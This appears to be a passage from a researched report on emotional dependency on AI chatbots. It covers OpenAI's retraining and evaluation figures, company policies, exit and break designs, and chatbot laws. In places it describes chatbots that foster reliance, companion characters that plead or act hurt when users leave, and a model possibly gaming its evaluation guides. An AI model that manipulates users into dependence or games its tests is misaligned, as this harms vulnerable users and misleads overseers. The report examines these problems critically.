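Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how to word reminders and when to send or withhold them. A reminder may do little harm during a chat about football but a lot during a conversation about having no friends. A three-hour timer would go off in either conversation, and it would never go off for someone who talks to ChatGPT for a few minutes each morning. To test reminders properly, researchers would have to vary them at random among people who already have a companion chatbot and follow those people for months, because a reminder could make someone sadder at first but less attached months later.

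### Training the model to encourage other relationships

OpenAI has tried to reduce dependency by changing how ChatGPT replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional reliance as showing signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, consulted clinicians about them, and trained the model to follow them.

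In OpenAI's example, a user tells ChatGPT that she prefers talking to AIs like it over real people. ChatGPT thanks her, says it is there to add to what people give her, not replace them, and points out that people can surprise and challenge her. It ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT easier or better than talking to people. The technology newsletter Platformer criticized this ending because it asks someone who may be growing too dependent to describe what she likes about the chatbot. A therapist might ask the same question to find out what is missing from her friendships, but a therapy session ends after an hour, while ChatGPT's question invites another message in a conversation with no set end.

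OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| What OpenAI checked | Compared with | Unwanted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Down from 50% to 3% |
| 507 replies rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement. They compared the new model with a different baseline model, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also used its own guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so a model could do well on the automated test by learning what the guides reward. The clinicians judged independently, but they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies across the three areas OpenAI studied. In Singh and colleagues' CoMPASS benchmark, the two automated judges led to opposite conclusions in 10 of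 24 planned comparisons.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The estimate is uncertain, because even a good detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. For example, if 15 of every 10,000 users are too attached, and a detector catches 12 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it would raise about 10 false alarms. Almost half of the 22 people it flagged would not be too attached. The detector could also easily miss users who depend on ChatGPT but never mention their feelings for it, such as a nurse who writes to it only about her shifts and her sister.

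Testing single replies can miss problems, since a chatbot may discourage emotional reliance at first but encourage it later in the conversation. OpenAI now also tests models in long conversations in which simulated users put pressure on them, and measures the share of replies that comply with company policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. The company did not find this drop statistically significant and saw no increase in bad replies in real use.

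Even at these scores, violations can add up over a long conversation. If each reply independently had a 96.1% chance of complying, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 45% chance (0.961²⁰) of containing no violation. At 98.9%, the chance would be 80%. Real violations probably cluster in a few conversations, and OpenAI chose hard cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Still, the calculation shows how much a difference of under three percentage points could matter to someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour.

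OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in a separate test for users under 18. The card also sets a rule, for users of all ages, that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's tests of this kind check only whether a model broke policy. They don't track how its replies affect the user. A user could get faultless replies from ChatGPT every morning and still lie awake when it is down. OpenAI has developed a way to carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, which would suit dependency because it builds up over months of harmless exchanges. But OpenAI says this work focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

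The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing whether changing a chatbot's replies reduces dependency. The dependency profile was less common among users of the cold versions. This supports retraining models, although OpenAI is trying to redirect attached users rather than make its model cold.

### What companies say about users' other relationships

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, to make explicit that the models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. In March 2026, it described a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

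OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on October 29, 2026. The revision organizes the guidance around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds a passage on how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what people want.

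The new version, however, is based on faithfulness to human intent, and a lonely person can intend two things at once. The nurse wants to hear that she was right about the quarrel, but she also wants her sister back. Her saved conversations contain far more evidence of the first wish because she usually asks for comfort. If ChatGPT infers her intentions from them, it could serve the wish that its own earlier replies have strengthened.

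Anthropic addresses this more directly in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also show concern for the person having other good sources of support. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, the nurse could rely on a chatbot to write to her landlord, but she would probably not choose to need one to sleep. The standard is harder to apply in practice because she uses the chatbot when she is upset, and seldom when she is reflecting. Claude models encouraged reliance least in the CoMPASS benchmark, though the main judge was an Anthropic model.

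### Breaks, age limits and ways to leave

OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These are designed for people who lose track of time, so they might help someone who stays up until four in the morning role-playing a fantasy story, but they would not affect a short daily habit. The October 2025 report gives detailed figures for ChatGPT's new replies but none for how users respond to the reminders.

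Axios reported in 2025 that ChatGPT users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission until they are 18. At the time, OpenAI was about to let parents link their accounts to their children's. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI also trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. These rules depend on estimating a user's age correctly.

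An age limit can prevent new bonds, but it also breaks existing ones. In October 2025, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then phased the chats out over about a month. A gradual ending gives teenagers time to say goodbye and look for other company. It may also prolong the loss, and a month is short for someone who has talked to a character every night for a year.

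De Freitas proposes a more selective approach based on attachment. Companies would keep the features that make a chatbot dependable, including constant availability and empathy. They would remove those that make it unreliable or hard to leave, such as abrupt updates, inconsistent replies in a crisis, and characters that act hurt when the user says goodbye. An auditor could check whether each feature supports the user or holds her back. His team's experiments on goodbyes give some support for the last change, but they didn't test whether it makes anyone less dependent.

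Namvarpour and colleagues want users to control what a chatbot remembers, to be able to take their data elsewhere, and to get technical and emotional help with leaving. They also cite proposals that companies give notice before a companion disappears. Deleting a chatbot's memories may make it easier to stop using it, but exporting conversations lets a user rebuild the same companion on another app. Portable data protects users from losing a companion suddenly and from being tied to a company because it holds their history, but it may leave them just as dependent.

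When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested the sudden loss and the company reversed course, according to the post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. The post also cites Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. He suggested that chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions and nudge users to start new chats, which would bring back the natural endings that human conversations have. He also suggested that companies have support staff ready to step in.

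Many users try to stop without help from the company. In the Reddit accounts that Shen and colleagues collected, deleting the app or the account worked for some people and failed for others. Some replaced the chatbot with similar activities, such as writing stories, roleplaying with people or joining other fans of the same characters. One user deleted the app and replaced AI with "gratifying relationships". *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes people who quit because they noticed harm to their mental health, and others who suffered after stopping.

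These are the only remedies here that follow from the unmet-need explanation, because they replace what the chatbot provided. They are also the least tested. People who quit successfully may be the ones who had friends to go back to, and those who failed may never have posted about it.

### What the laws require

In September 2025, Robbie Torney of the campaign group Common Sense Media told a US Senate committee that "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments" would not solve the problem (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, reports that US state legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law.

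New York's companion chatbot law took effect on November 5, 2025. Besides the reminders, it requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek fines from companies that don't comply.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Companies must also publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Before passing the bill, legislators removed the provision aimed most directly at dependency, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features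 that encourage more use.

State limits on AI therapy address a different problem. A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to patients in their place. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. These laws may reduce the therapeutic misconception. But they apply to what companies offer, so they do little for the many people who confide in a general assistant not advertised as a therapist. They could even send more people to general assistants by keeping purpose-built chatbots off the market.

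In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The rules would forbid companies from designing services to replace users' social contact or make them addicted. Companies would have to assess how dependent users are and intervene if they find signs of addiction. They would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours and let them leave without obstruction. If a user talked explicitly of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

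| | Disclosure that it is AI | Crisis response | Dependency itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York companion law** | Yes, repeated every three hours | Yes | Only through the reminders |
| **California SB 243** | Yes, repeated for minors | Yes | Only break reminders for minors |
| **Illinois and Nevada therapy limits** | Not their main purpose | No | No |
| **China's draft rules** | Yes | Yes, with a human taking over | Yes |

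The American laws focus on disclosure and crises, probably because those rules are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a message appeared after three hours, but would struggle to prove that a friendly reply had made someone dependent. The Chinese draft tries to address dependence itself, which is harder and intrudes more on privacy. To assess how dependent the nurse is, a company would have to analyze her most intimate conversations, and it could make a mistake as easily as the detector in the earlier example.

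### Colder replies and people with no one else

Most of these remedies, such as making the chatbot colder, may weaken the user's bond with it, but they may also drive away people who have no other support.

*Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 preprint, argues for more distance because treating a chatbot as a social being is misleading, and design choices that suggest personality and warmth exploit a basic human bias. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* accepts that safeguards will sometimes be awkward, but argues that clumsy ones are better than none and calls a robotic persona "not the worst thing". In the British trial, users' average health was about the same after a month with a cold version as with a warm one, which supports this view for the average user.

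Campos-Castillo wants to protect vulnerable users without taking away the benefits some of them get, since a chatbot may be the only place where they feel safe sharing their emotions. One person quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) wrote that "sometimes this is the only place where it feels like someone is there". The paper also notes that standardized replies can spoil the sense of authenticity people look for when distressed. Some users in the study of risk and dependency on Reddit felt "pushed away" after an update changed their companion.

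The trial can't show what happens to such people, because its participants had agreed to keep talking to whichever version they got. Outside a study, a user who finds ChatGPT cold can switch to a companion app that pleads with her to stay. One company's restraint could then leave her worse off, which is an argument for rules that apply to all companies.

A chatbot might be able to be kind without encouraging reliance. CoMPASS, by Singh and colleagues, treats ordinary sympathy for a distressed user as neutral and marks a model down only for replies that strengthen the user's dependence. The better models managed both, at least with simulated users, who cannot feel rejected. But in the British trial, attachment was strongest when the chatbot was moderately warm, so people would probably still bond with a kind one.

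De Freitas would accept that, because he thinks a bond with a dependable chatbot can do people good, but someone who regards the bond as a mistake would not. The nurse could probably manage with a less warm chatbot, since she can still call her sister, but someone with nowhere else to turn might lose a good deal. To find out, researchers would have to give isolated people chatbots that differ in warmth, leave them free to stop using them, and record whether those who stopped turned to other people, a warmer app or nobody.
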